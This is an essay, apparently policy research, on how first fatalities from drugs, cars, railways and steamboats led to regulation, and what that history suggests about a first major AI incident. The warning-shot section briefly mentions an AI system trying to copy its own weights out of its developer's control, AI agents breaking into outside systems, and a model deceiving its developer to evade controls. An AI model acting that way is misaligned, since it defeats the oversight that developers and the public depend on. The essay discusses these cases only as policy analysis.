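# How first deaths from new technologies shaped regulation, and what they suggest about a first major AI incident

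## What counts as a first fatality, and what would a proportionate response to it be?

Some deaths from new technologies have led to a national law within months, while others have led to one decades later or not at all. People who work on AI policy are now interested in this history, and many of them expect governments to act only after something has gone badly wrong.

In the autumn of 1937, more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of an early antibacterial drug that its maker had never tested for toxicity (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). President Franklin Roosevelt signed a new federal drug law on 25 June 1938 (US Food and Drug Administration, *Part II 1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*).

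Henry Bliss was the first American on record to die after being hit by a car. An electric taxi struck him in Manhattan on 13 September 1899 (Smithsonian magazine, *On This Day in 1899, a Car Fatally Struck a Pedestrian*). President Lyndon Johnson signed the first federal vehicle-safety law almost 67 years later, by which time more than 1.5 million Americans had died on the roads (LBJ Library, *Remarks at the Signing of the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety*, 1966).

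The comparison is a little unfair, because a single product killed the victims of 1937 within weeks, while Bliss was one man in a city where trams and horse-drawn carriages already killed pedestrians. We also can't tell from the dates alone whether either law was any good.

### Which death is the first

Trains had killed people before 1830, when Stephenson's *Rocket* ran over the British politician William Huskisson at the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway. Writers often name him as the first person killed by a train, as Winn does in *First Fatalities*, in the magazine History Today. The Londonist writer M@, in *The MP Who Was Killed By Stephenson's Rocket*, counts at least five fatal railway accidents in the 1820s. Guinness World Records' *First rail fatality* names David Brook, a carpenter who was walking home from Leeds along a coal line in a sleet storm in December 1821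 and did not hear the train behind him. *British Railway Disasters* adds an unnamed woman, said to have been a blind beggar, who died on the Stockton and Darlington line later that decade. Brook is first only if we exclude a locomotive boiler explosion that killed 16 people, most of them sightseers, in 1815.

Huskisson's death was the first railway accident that the press reported widely, M@ notes, and the prime minister was there to see it. Lawmakers can only respond to deaths they hear about, so it is useful to define a first fatality as the first death that people widely attribute to a technology, even though it is often not the first that occurred.

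That still leaves room for argument, mostly about what counts as the technology. Winn names Mary Ward, who fell from an experimental steam car in Ireland in 1869, as the first person killed by a car. Bridget Driscoll, hit by a car in London in 1896, was the first pedestrian killed, and Bliss was the first American. The definition matters more for medicines. Walter Campbell, who ran the FDA in 1937, reminded the public that another new drug, dinitrophenol, had been killing and blinding people for some years before the elixir went on sale. Congress acted in under a year if the technology is the elixir alone, but it was slow if the technology is untested new drugs in general.

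### Warning shots

A warning shot is an event, short of the worst case, that makes a larger future danger visible to the public and to governments. It need not kill anyone, and a first fatality may not serve as a warning shot. The New York Times report of Bliss's accident, quoted in Smithsonian magazine, named the cab's driver and added that tram drivers knew the spot as a dangerous stretch, so it tied the accident to one driver and one street. The elixir deaths, however, were a warning shot, because Campbell could argue that firms were making new, barely tested drugs almost daily and that more such poisonings would follow.

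Writers on AI risk define "warning shot" differently. The EA Forum's glossary entry *Warning shot* reserves the term for a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of human extinction, or of something comparably final, by making people worry about the next one. It calls lesser events that raise concern "warning signs". Hardly anything in the history of technology meets that standard. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets the bar lower, at a limited disaster that would do for advanced AI what Chernobyl did for nuclear power. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, sets it lower still. Its criteria for a successful warning shot include that the event be sudden and unexpected and that people blame AI for it, whether or not AI was responsible. Its candidates include catching an AI system trying to copy its own weights, the learned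 numbers that make up the model, out of its developer's control.

The broad sense is better for comparing history with AI. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside computer systems and nobody died. A definition that required a catastrophe, or even a death, would exclude those incidents.

An AI system caught in the middle of an escape would be a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. A near miss can serve as a warning shot only if people outside the company hear about it, and current law does little to ensure that they do. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) examines the EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on the developers of the most advanced models, and finds that in most cases both require developers to report an incident only if it has caused harm. Under the California law, copying a model's weights out of the company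 counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or damage to property. The paper finds only one reporting trigger that does not require confirmed harm, which is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* objects to the whole idea of a warning shot. It calls the term circular in practice, because people say that a warning shot will convince them and then count only the events that did convince them as warning shots. This objection is fair against any definition that includes the response. It is weaker against one that requires only visibility, since a danger can be plain to everybody and still change nothing. *Strategic Preemption* models how that could happen among companies racing to build advanced AI. A warning shot raises each company's estimate of the harm a disaster would do. But the disaster would hurt the leader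 and the follower alike, so the harm cancels out when a company compares leading with following. In the model, a warning shot slows the race only if it changes the payoffs, for instance by making companies liable for the damage.

### How to judge a response

Responses fall into four rough classes. A proportionate response is a rule that addresses the cause of the harm and imposes a burden in keeping with the risk it removes. An excessive response, which may be a rule or a retreat from the technology, does more harm, through deaths or lost benefits, than it prevents. A misdirected response is a rule or penalty aimed at something other than the cause of the harm. An inadequate response is no binding change, or one too weak to affect the cause. The classes overlap. Imprisoning an operator for a design fault is misdirected, and also inadequate if the design stays the same.

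The usual way to judge whether a response is proportionate is to calculate its cost per life saved. Suppose a firm sells 500,000 home heaters a year, and one of them kills somebody. Engineers propose a cut-off valve that would add $200 to the cost of each heater, or $100 million for a year's sales. If the valve cut the number of people killed by those heaters over their working lives from 12 to 2, it would save ten lives at $10 million each.

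The valve is worth its cost by the US Department of Transportation's measure. The department values a statistical life at $14.2 million in analyses that use 2025 as their base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The figure is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks. At this rate, cutting one person's chance of dying by 1 in 100,000 is worth $142. The valve would not be worth its cost if it prevented fewer than about seven deaths, and if it prevented only two, it would cost $50 million per death prevented, which looks excessive. But after a single death, nobody knows how many deaths the valve would prevent.

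Governments have also never paid a uniform price to save lives. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected estimates for 587 measures in the United States. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion for each year of life saved. The median was $42,000 overall, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million for toxin control, nearly 60 times the injury figure. If each person the valve saves would have lived another 40 years, the valve costs $250,000 per year of life. That is more than the median for injury prevention, even allowing for three decades of inflation, and less than the median for toxin control. "In keeping with the risk" therefore covers a wide range of costs, and it is fair to call a rule excessive only when its cost is well above that range.

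A rule that imposes little burden is still a poor fit if it would not have prevented the death had it been in force beforehand. Federal officials seized the elixir in 1937 for misbranding, because the word "elixir" implied alcohol and the product contained none. Ballentine writes that the FDA could have brought no charge if the maker had called it a "solution", yet accurate labelling would not have saved anyone. American road safety had a similar gap for much longer. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021) describes how, until the 1960s, the people working on road safety tried to improve roads and drivers but not vehicles.

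The effect of a rule also depends on what people go back to. Suppose the heaters replace old stoves that would have killed 40 people over the same years. A ban on the heaters would then save 12 lives and lose 40. Even the valve rule would lose some lives this way. If the extra $200 persuades one buyer in twenty to keep the old stove, those 25,000 stoves kill two people, and the rule saves about eight lives instead of ten. These deaths are easy to miss because nobody reports a death from an old stove as the result of a rule about heaters.

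### Policy windows

Whether and when a rule passes depends on more than how well it is designed. The usual account of the timing comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who argued in a 1984 book that three streams run through government more or less independently. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a thing government should fix. In the policy stream, experts work up proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and the public mood. A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, so that a law can pass. It helps to have what Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, whom *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, describes as people who put time, energy and money into tying their preferred solution to a current problem. A shocking death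 supplies the problem and perhaps some of the politics, but not a proposal. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) cites Birkland's earlier finding that such events do not open windows automatically, and that much depends on how clear the cause is and whether organised groups are ready to push. The drug bill that passed in 1938 had spent five years in Congress, about four of them before the poisonings, so the speed of the law owes a good deal to that earlier work. Scholars have often applied Kingdon's scheme loosely, as DeLeo and colleagues acknowledge, and once a law has passed, it is not hard to find three streams that met.

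### What to record about each case

Five facts make the episodes comparable.

- Who took the blame, whether victim, operator, maker or the technology itself. Police charged the driver of the cab that hit Bliss with manslaughter. The owner of the firm that made the elixir denied any responsibility. Blame is worth recording because rules tend to land on whoever carries it.
- The regulatory lag, which is the time from the first fatality to the first binding national rule that responded to the danger. For the elixir it was about eight and a half months, counting from the first reports that doctors sent to the American Medical Association. Only a national rule stops the clock, so a country with a long lag may have had plenty of local rules in the meantime.
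- The deaths that had accumulated by then. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* puts the elixir's toll at 105 patients, against the 1.5 million in Johnson's speech. Such totals depend on how many people used the technology and for how long, as well as on how dangerous it was.
- Whether an agency or a bill already existed. In 1937 both did. For cars, the national traffic safety agency arrived only with the legislation of 1966.
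- Whether the rule addressed the cause. The 1938 law required proof of safety before a new drug went on sale, the very step that the elixir's maker had skipped. The 1966 vehicle law is harder to score. Johnson presented it as protection for the driver in a crash, and Bliss was on foot. A companion law that Johnson signed the same day asked the states to meet standards for pedestrian safety, but a car that better protects the people inside it would have done nothing for a man under its wheels.

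## How much does one death reveal about a risk, and why do people react to some deaths so strongly?

Whether a safety rule is worth its cost depends on how many deaths it would prevent, and a government that has seen only one death has to guess that number. How accurate the guess can be depends on how much people had already used the technology and whether investigators can find out what caused the death.

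### What a count of one can show

If deaths happen independently and at a steady average rate, the number in any period follows a Poisson distribution. Statisticians can then work backwards from the count to the rates that could plausibly have produced it. For a count of one, the exact 95% interval for the expected number of deaths is about 0.025 to 5.57, a 220-fold range. An expected number of 0.025 would give only a 2.5% chance of any deaths (1 − e^(−0.0253) = 0.025), and 5.57 would give only a 2.5% chance of one or fewer (e^(−5.57) × (1 + 5.57) = 0.025).

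In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The fleet had passed 2 million miles the previous December and had probably driven about 3 million by the time of the crash. One death in 3 million miles is a rate of 33 deaths per 100 million miles, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 186. The rate for ordinary American driving was about 1.2. On this evidence, the cars might have been anywhere from a little safer than human drivers to about 150 times as dangerous.

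We can also ask how likely exactly one death would have been if the cars were as safe as human drivers, or ten times as dangerous, and so on.

| Danger compared with human drivers | Deaths expected in 3 million miles | Chance of exactly one death |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.036 | 3.5% |
| 10 times | 0.36 | 25% |
| 30 times | 1.08 | 37% |
| 100 times | 3.6 | 10% |

A fleet a hundred times more dangerous than human drivers is less than three times as likely to have exactly one death as one that is as safe as they are. A single death is better evidence of a fleet whose safety falls somewhere between the two.

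Even this calculation is fragile. If the fleet had driven only 2 million miles, the bottom of the interval would have been 1.27, just above the human rate, and the cars could have been called statistically significantly more dangerous than human drivers. The interval also assumes that we chose the 3 million miles in advance, when we actually stopped counting at the crash. Allowing for that lowers the top of the interval to about 123 and leaves the bottom unchanged. Several other firms were testing cars too. If ten firms had each driven 3 million miles as safely as people do, there would have been a 30% chance that at least one of them had killed somebody, and people would then have focused on that firm. Finally, the two rates aren't directly comparable, because the human rate includes drunk drivers and country roads at night, while Uber's cars had a person at the wheel who was supposed to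 take over.

A clean record shows little at this scale either. A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without killing anyone before we could say with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers.

Investigating a death can reveal far more about a risk than counting deaths. Once chemists found the poison in Elixir Sulfanilamide, they knew that every bottle was dangerous, and they would have learned little more from further deaths. A single death is most informative when its cause is present in every copy of the product.

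### Dread and the unknown

Statistics of this kind do not explain why some deaths alarm people and others don't. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) cites federal figures estimating that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, about 100 a day. Very few of those deaths made national news.

Psychologists began to measure such differences in the 1970s, partly in response to an engineer, Chauncey Starr. In 1969 Starr argued that societies reach a roughly optimal balance of risk and benefit by trial and error, so accident and economic data can show which risks people accept. He concluded that the public will tolerate about 1,000 times more risk from a voluntary activity such as skiing than from an involuntary one with the same benefit. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein note in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that this method rests on many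 questionable assumptions. For example, people may tolerate a risk only because they can't do anything about it.

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues therefore directly asked 76 participants from the League of Women Voters in Oregon about 30 activities and technologies, from vaccination to handguns. Some judged how risky each one was to society and others judged its benefits, giving the lowest item a 10 and scoring the rest in proportion. Everyone then said how much safer, if at all, each one would have to be before its risk was acceptable. They also used seven-point scales to rate all 30 on nine characteristics, including whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers.

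Many of the ratings rose and fell together. When people called a risk voluntary, they also tended to call it controllable and well known. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding such groups, reduced the nine scales to two factors, dread risk and unknown risk. Dread risk combines a perceived lack of control, catastrophic potential, a fatal outcome and involuntary exposure. Unknown risk covers hazards that are new, unobservable, delayed in their effects and poorly understood by science. Involuntary exposure belonged with unknown risk in the 1978 data and moved towards dread risk only later.

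Nuclear power has been the standard example of a dreaded technology ever since. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) reports an online repeat of the study, done in 2013 with the same 30 items. Some of the average ratings show how differently people saw nuclear power and cars.

| Scale, 1 to 7 | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Involuntary = 7 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Controllable by the person exposed = 7 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
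| Kills many people at once = 7 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Dreaded at a gut level = 7 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| Harm is delayed = 7 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Old and familiar = 7 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| Unknown to science = 7 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

Dread matters most for regulation. In the data that Slovic and colleagues reviewed, the higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was, the more they wanted the risk reduced, and the stricter the rules they wanted. Experts' ratings of risk followed expected annual deaths. When researchers asked laypeople to estimate annual deaths, their answers were fairly close to the technical figures, but they rated risk differently from experts because they took the word to mean more than the number of deaths.

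These findings are average ratings across a list of very different hazards, and they depend on the scales the researchers chose. When the psychologists Johnson and Tversky instead asked people which hazards were similar, they got a different map, with homicide close to war and terrorism even though their ratings on the usual scales were very different. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected in 1982 that the whole approach ignores the social processes that lead a society to fear some risks and overlook others. Slovic and colleagues accepted that no map of risk is universal, but they still thought theirs could help forecast reactions to particular technologies.

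### Why the number of victims is a poor guide

Some risk analysts estimated an accident's impact on society from the number of people it killed. In their formula, an accident that kills N people has an impact proportional to N to the power α. If α is 1, a hundred deaths count the same whether they happen together or separately. A common view was that α should be larger, because a disaster seems worse than the same number of deaths spread out. With α = 2, one accident that kills 100 people counts 100 times as much as 100 accidents that kill one person each.

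Acting on this weighting would have strange results. A regulator using α = 2 would accept 9,999 deaths in separate accidents to prevent one accident that killed 100. Money for safety is limited, as Slovic and colleagues point out, so giving extra weight to large accidents means more deaths in small ones.

The formula also doesn't help with first fatalities. One to any power is one, so an accident with a single victim has the same weight whether a tram or a self-driving car caused it. An accident with no victims has a weight of zero. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff rejected the model in 1984. Their most dramatic counterexample was the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, which caused no immediate deaths but changed the nuclear industry greatly, an effect that no function of N alone could have predicted.

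They argued that the formula leaves out what people learn from an accident. An accident's signal value is how much people think it reveals about future accidents of the same kind, apart from the harm it did. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) gives the example of a train wreck, which may kill many people but cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends, because everybody understands railways. By contrast, a small accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory can have enormous consequences if people see it as the first of many.

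Reacting strongly to a first death could make sense, because it can change the estimated risk far more than a later death does. One standard way to make a rough estimate of a rate from very few events is to add half an event to the count, to allow for ignorance, and divide by the amount of use. The first death from a new technology then raises the count from 0.5 to 1.5, which triples the estimated death rate. One more death on American roads in 2025 would have raised the estimated rate there by about 0.003%.

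After an accident, people also judge which other products are dangerous partly by their resemblance to the one involved. Johnson and Tversky observed that after somebody poisoned packets of the painkiller Tylenol in 1982, the public seemed to become afraid of other over-the-counter medicines but not of food, which would have been as easy to tamper with. They also suspected that much of the argument over nuclear power came from its resemblance to nuclear war. After the first death from a new technology, people may therefore fear products that don't share its fault or overlook some that do, which can lead to a misdirected rule.

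### How alarm grows and spreads

Signal value might explain why a careful person changes her mind about a risk after one death. But most people hear of the death from others and judge it quickly, and for several reasons they can react more or less strongly than the evidence warrants.

The simplest explanation for strong reactions to some deaths is the availability heuristic, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1973. People judge how often something happens by how easily they can think of examples. This usually works, since common events are easier to remember, but vivid details and news coverage also make events memorable. In the 1970s, Sarah Lichtenstein and her colleagues asked people to estimate the frequency of 41 causes of death. Participants judged homicide about as common as stroke, which killed about 11 times as many Americans.

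Fox-Glassman and Weber suspected the same effect in their own results. Their participants scored private flying, handguns, skiing and mountaineering much higher for killing many people at once than participants had in 1978. A plane crash in San Francisco and a mass shooting in Florida had been in the news weeks before they answered, and avalanches had killed groups of people in the previous 18 months. But a matching disaster is easy to find after seeing a surprising score.

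*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) goes beyond availability, which concerns one person's thinking, and tries to describe how news of a hazard spreads between people. It compares the news to a signal passing through relay stations, which include scientists, public agencies, the news media, campaign groups and friends. Each one selects part of the information, interprets it, attaches values to it and passes on a changed version. People then act on what they have heard, which has further effects, such as falling property prices, higher insurance costs, new regulation and distrust of other technologies.

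The same process can make a risk seem smaller. Kasperson and colleagues mention indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt, all well-documented hazards that attracted relatively little public interest. The distortion can begin with experts. In 1984, when Americans were worried about chemicals in food and groundwater, the Environmental Protection Agency focused on those two routes when it assessed ethylene dibromide, a fumigant for soil and grain. The agency knew that leaded petrol also exposed many people to the chemical through the air. From the start, journalists, politicians and the public heard about the chemical in food and water but not in the air.

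The framework is flexible enough to fit almost any reaction to a death, and its creators left open whether it could ever predict which deaths people will amplify and which they will ignore.

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how belief in a danger can spread in a cascade. A cascade starts because people who know little about a danger sensibly rely on what others say about it. If several neighbours each have a weak hunch about a new device, the first two might say that it is dangerous. The third suspected that it was safe, but two opinions outweigh her one, so she says that it is dangerous too. The fourth now hears three people agree, although only two of them were reporting their own view. People who still have doubts may also keep quiet to avoid seeming callous about the victims. The more people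 repeat the claim, the more easily everyone can recall it, and the more common the danger seems. Activists, journalists or companies who understand this process can start a cascade on purpose.

Kuran and Sunstein worried that cascades push lawmakers into expensive rules against minor dangers, and they wanted regulators to be better insulated from short-term public pressure. But to an observer, a cascade looks much like many people learning something true. A cascade can also make people less worried, as each takes comfort from the others' calm. Judging whether an alarm is justified requires counting the independent pieces of evidence behind it, which is difficult in the weeks after a death.

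Sunstein's 2002 article "Probability Neglect" describes how people who are frightened enough by an outcome attend to how bad it would be and hardly at all to how likely it is. Some of the best support comes from an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a risk. The typical participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was a painful electric shock, the amounts were $7 and $10, so a 99-fold increase in the probability of a shock raised the amount by less than half. The sums were hypothetical, and a laboratory question about shocks is very different from a vote on a safety law. But if the result carries over, telling a frightened public that another death is very unlikely will do little to calm it.

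### How well do these explanations stand up?

The best-known evidence that dread affects behaviour outside the laboratory comes from the months after the September 2001 hijackings, when many Americans stopped flying and some drove instead. Driving is more dangerous than flying the same distance. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared fatal crashes in those months with the average for the same months of the previous five years. In 2004 he estimated that about 350 extra people had died on the roads by the end of 2001, more than had died aboard the four planes. In 2006 he extended the period to twelve months and estimated about 1,500 extra deaths.

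The normal toll was about 42,000 a year, so an extra 1,500 deaths is an increase of less than 4%. The estimate also depends on how many people would have died on the roads without the attacks. In a 2009 paper, the economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon tried to allow for other influences on road deaths and concluded that as many as 2,300 might be due to the attacks. In the same year, Jenny Su and her colleagues found that road deaths and impaired driving had risen in the Northeast, which they attributed to stress. Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 that distance from New York mattered, but that the availability of roads and cars explained more of the difference between states.

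The switch to driving therefore probably killed some people. It is less certain that dread caused the switch. Airports also had longer queues and fewer flights that autumn, which would have led some people to drive even if they weren't afraid to fly. The effect also did not appear everywhere. After bombers attacked commuter trains in Madrid in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for a while, but Alejandro López-Rousseau found no matching rise in driving or road deaths.

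The psychometric results have held up only in part. Fox-Glassman and Weber kept the answers of 75 people, who ranked the 30 hazards in nearly the same order as the Oregon volunteers had 35 years earlier. The rank correlation was 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. The same two factors appeared again, but dread had become more influential.

The link between perceived risk and the wish to reduce it was strong in 1978 but not detectable in 2013. In 1978 the correlation was 0.66 among people who had first rated risks and 0.75 among those who had first rated benefits. In 2013 it was 0.19 and 0.25, too small to distinguish from zero in either group. The 2013 participants rated handguns the riskiest item on the list but, on average, judged their current risk to be about acceptable. Those who had first rated risks wanted cars to be 7.9 times safer and nuclear power only 2.5 times safer, the reverse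 of what one would expect if dread drove the demand for regulation.

Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that the link may have weakened because people now believe scientists understand all 30 hazards well. If so, the link might still hold for a new technology. The individual figures deserve little weight, since only 33 people rated risks, and they also wanted skiing to be 12 times safer.

Other researchers have questioned the two factors themselves. *Public health crisis as a stress test* examined American perceptions of Covid-19, mpox and the vaccines against them, and found that the nine measures did not always fall into the dread and unknown groups. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (2024) covers 1,004 sources of risk and reports better predictions using embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning derived from language. Dread is probably a real part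 of how people see risk, but a hazard's place on a two-factor map only roughly predicts how they will react to it.

### When a strong reaction is reasonable

Kasperson and colleagues argued that public alarm can correct for an omission in technical risk analyses. These analyses usually multiply the probability of an accident by the deaths and damage it would cause, and leave out indirect effects such as lost trust in institutions. They also denied that there is any "true" risk for society to distort. That is hard to accept when judging laws, because investigators can count the dead, and a ban that prevents 12 deaths but causes 40 is a bad one regardless of how people felt about the hazard.

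A better defence of strong reactions is that little is known about a new technology's risks. When hardly anyone has used it, the first death should raise estimates of its danger, the true death rate could plausibly be alarmingly high, and a pause does little immediate harm. Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars covers 4 million miles a year. Even if the cars never killed anyone and replaced ordinary driving mile for mile, stopping them for a year would lead to only about 0.05 more deaths on average. If they were in fact a hundred times as dangerous as human drivers, stopping them would save nearly five lives. The greater harm would come from any delay in making safer cars common, which is very hard to estimate.

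This argument supports a temporary halt better than a permanent one, because as people use a technology more, the evidence improves and a halt becomes more disruptive. Familiar dangers still need attention. A hundred more road deaths today would teach us almost nothing new about the risk of driving, but a good rule could prevent some of them.

### Where people place AI

On this account, AI should provoke strong reactions. Rafe and colleagues call it a typical case of high novelty and low control, but they take this from earlier work and did not measure it. *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) reports an April 2025 survey that asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT, to rate seven digital hazards on the dread and unknown scales. Generative AI was the only one rated high on both.

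Yet the same workers rated generative AI and ordinary internet browsing as the least risky of the seven hazards, well below malware and stolen passwords. For every hazard, workers who felt more dread saw more risk, while unfamiliarity made little difference. AI stood out mainly for being unfamiliar, the quality with the least effect on perceived risk. The list contained only digital hazards, so the results can't show how AI compares with nuclear power or cars. The questionnaire also defined generative AI as software that produces text, images and video, so workers weren't rating agents that break into computer systems.

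Larger surveys have covered AI without using the two scales. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,519 American adults from October 2025. Almost half (48.6%) thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, but 24.1% thought it was that risky for themselves. About 70% expected AI to have unintended harmful consequences, and 22% agreed that generative AI can make the right decisions without human supervision. These answers are at least consistent with people feeling that they lack control.

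Rafe and colleagues sorted 5,255 American adults into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI, and placed 29.1% in a group they called "Extreme Alarm". People who worried more about AI also tended to see speeding and drunk driving as more serious problems where they lived. Some of what looks like fear of AI may therefore be a general tendency to worry.

Because the dread scale gives so much weight to catastrophe, it also matters which harms people fear from AI. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. According to a summary by DIZH, a Zurich research initiative on digitalisation, participants were more concerned about present harms such as job losses and discrimination than about AI threatening humanity, and dramatic warnings did not change that. PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people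 weigh AI's risks* describes a German survey in which perceived benefit was by far the best predictor of how people valued an AI scenario. Perceived risk was a weaker predictor, and how likely people thought the scenario was had no significant effect. This resembles probability neglect, although the survey asked how likely the scenario was to come true, not how likely it was to cause harm.

People may dread a technology without considering it a priority. According to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), polls show broad support for strong AI regulation, but AI ranks low when people compare it with other public issues. When an issue ranks low, officials and interest groups have more say over policy than the public does. A widely reported death could quickly move AI up the ranking, and people's existing views of AI would then matter much more to lawmakers.

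## What followed the first deaths on railways, steamboats, cars, aircraft and spacecraft?

Transport is a good test of whether a single shocking death changes the law, because fatal accidents tend to happen in public. Early victims included a former cabinet minister and an army officer flying with Orville Wright. Yet governments usually took years to pass national safety laws, and did so mostly in response to something other than the first death.

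### British railways

An engine killed William Huskisson on 15 September 1830, after his train stopped for water and several passengers climbed down to look around. Lady Wilton, a witness, said the engine was on the other line, "parading up and down merely to show its speed". Her account, reprinted in Weber State University's *The Modern Accident*, describes Huskisson as slow from age and ill health and bewildered by the shouting. The inquest jury ruled his death an accident, and the line was carrying paying passengers within days.

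Parliament did not create a railway inspectorate until August 1840, almost ten years after Huskisson's death. The Peel Web's *Railway accidents* traces the law to a select committee of 1839, not to a crash. The *Railway Regulation Act 1840* let the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, appoint inspectors. Companies had to notify the Board before they opened a line, but inspectors could not keep a line closed even if they thought it was dangerous. The Act also penalised trespassing on the track, the only provision that might have had a bearing on how Huskisson died, but he had been an invited guest.

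The *Railway Regulation Act 1842* went further by letting the Board postpone a new line's opening, a month at a time, if an inspector reported that it would endanger the public. A company that opened the line anyway faced a fine of £20 a day. Companies had 48 hours to report any accident that seriously injured a member of the public. The Board could also require them to report serious accidents that had hurt nobody, and no court could use those reports as evidence. In this respect the Act was broader than the present EU and Californian rules on AI incidents.

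Once a line was open, inspectors could do little more than give advice. In 1868 a passenger train hit runaway wagons at Abergele in Wales and caught fire. The accident killed 33 people, more than any earlier one on a British railway, according to Google Arts & Culture's *Death, Danger and Disaster on the Early Railway*. Parliament responded with the *Regulation of Railways Act, 1871* (Irish Statute Book), which let inspectors investigate accidents but denied them "any powers of interference in the affairs of any company".

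That was still the case on 12 June 1889, when a train carrying more than 900 people, many of them Sunday-school children, stalled near the top of a long slope outside Armagh in Ireland. A railway clerk on board decided to split the train so that the engine could take the front five vehicles over the top and come back for the other ten. The train had a simple type of vacuum brake, which worked only while an unbroken pipe connected the vehicles to the engine. Once the crew disconnected the pipe, only a hand brake in the last carriage and some stones under the wheels held the ten vehicles on a slope of 1 in 75. The engine rolled back slightly and set them moving. They ran a mile and a half downhill into the next train, which had left Armagh about 20 minutes after the first.

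The official report, transcribed in Sinton Family Trees' *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889*, counted 78 deaths by 8 July, including 22 children aged 15 or under. The British Newspaper Archive puts the final toll at 80, and The Irish Times' *A runaway disaster* puts it at 88.

Two precautions already used on other lines would probably have prevented the collision. One was an automatic brake, which comes on by itself when the brake pipe parts. The other was the block system, in which signalmen keep a train out of a stretch of line until the previous train has left it. The Armagh line relied instead on leaving enough time between trains. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, the minister in charge of the Board of Trade, confirmed in the Commons on 15 July that the railway company ran only 23 of its 518 miles on the block system and owned no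 engine or carriage with a brake that met the Board's requirements. The Board also recommended a guard's van at the tail of every train, but he told MPs that the Board had "no power to enforce this precaution".

The *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* became law on 30 August, 79 days after the collision. It let the Board order companies to adopt the block system, link their points and signals mechanically so that the two could not conflict, and fit passenger trains with brakes that came on automatically if the connection failed. Companies could borrow at up to 5% interest to pay for the work.

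The rule closely matched the cause of the Armagh accident. The Irish Times quotes the *Oxford Companion to British Railway History* as saying that the companies complied grudgingly and that serious accidents caused by inadequate brakes then ceased. Prosecutors also charged six railway officials over the accident, but no jury convicted any of them, so the improvement came from Parliament rather than the criminal courts.

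But the Act did much less about the usual causes of railway deaths. Oliphant (2014), in *Tort Law, Risk, and Technological Innovation in England*, reports about 1,300 railway deaths a year between 1872 and 1875. The total for those four years was about 65 times the toll at Armagh. More than half of the dead and injured were railway employees. The 1889 Act required companies to report their staff's overtime, but Parliament did not give the Board broad powers over the dangers of railway work until 1900.

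### American steamboats

Recorded deaths from boiler explosions on American steamboats go back to 1816, 22 years before Congress passed its first safety law. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, describe the debates of those years as reactions to spectacular explosions. After an explosion on the *Aetna* killed 13 people in New York harbour in 1824, a bill reached the House of Representatives but did not pass. In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis. Another bill failed, but the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers exploded, in what historians consider the first federal grant for scientific research. The institute's team blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved several popular theories, including one that water in the boiler broke down into hydrogen, which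 exploded.

The Senate passed a steamboat safety bill early in 1838. That April, the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati. Langlois and colleagues count 151 deaths, while Quartz puts the toll at 80. The House then acted, and the first federal safety regulation became law in July.

The law was weak. Local judges appointed inspectors, who had to examine each boiler twice a year, but the Act did not say what they should look for. An inspector's only income was the $5 that the boat's owner paid him for each inspection, so he had little reason to look hard. Even an honest inspector could learn almost nothing from looking at a boiler without testing it under pressure. The Act also treated any explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

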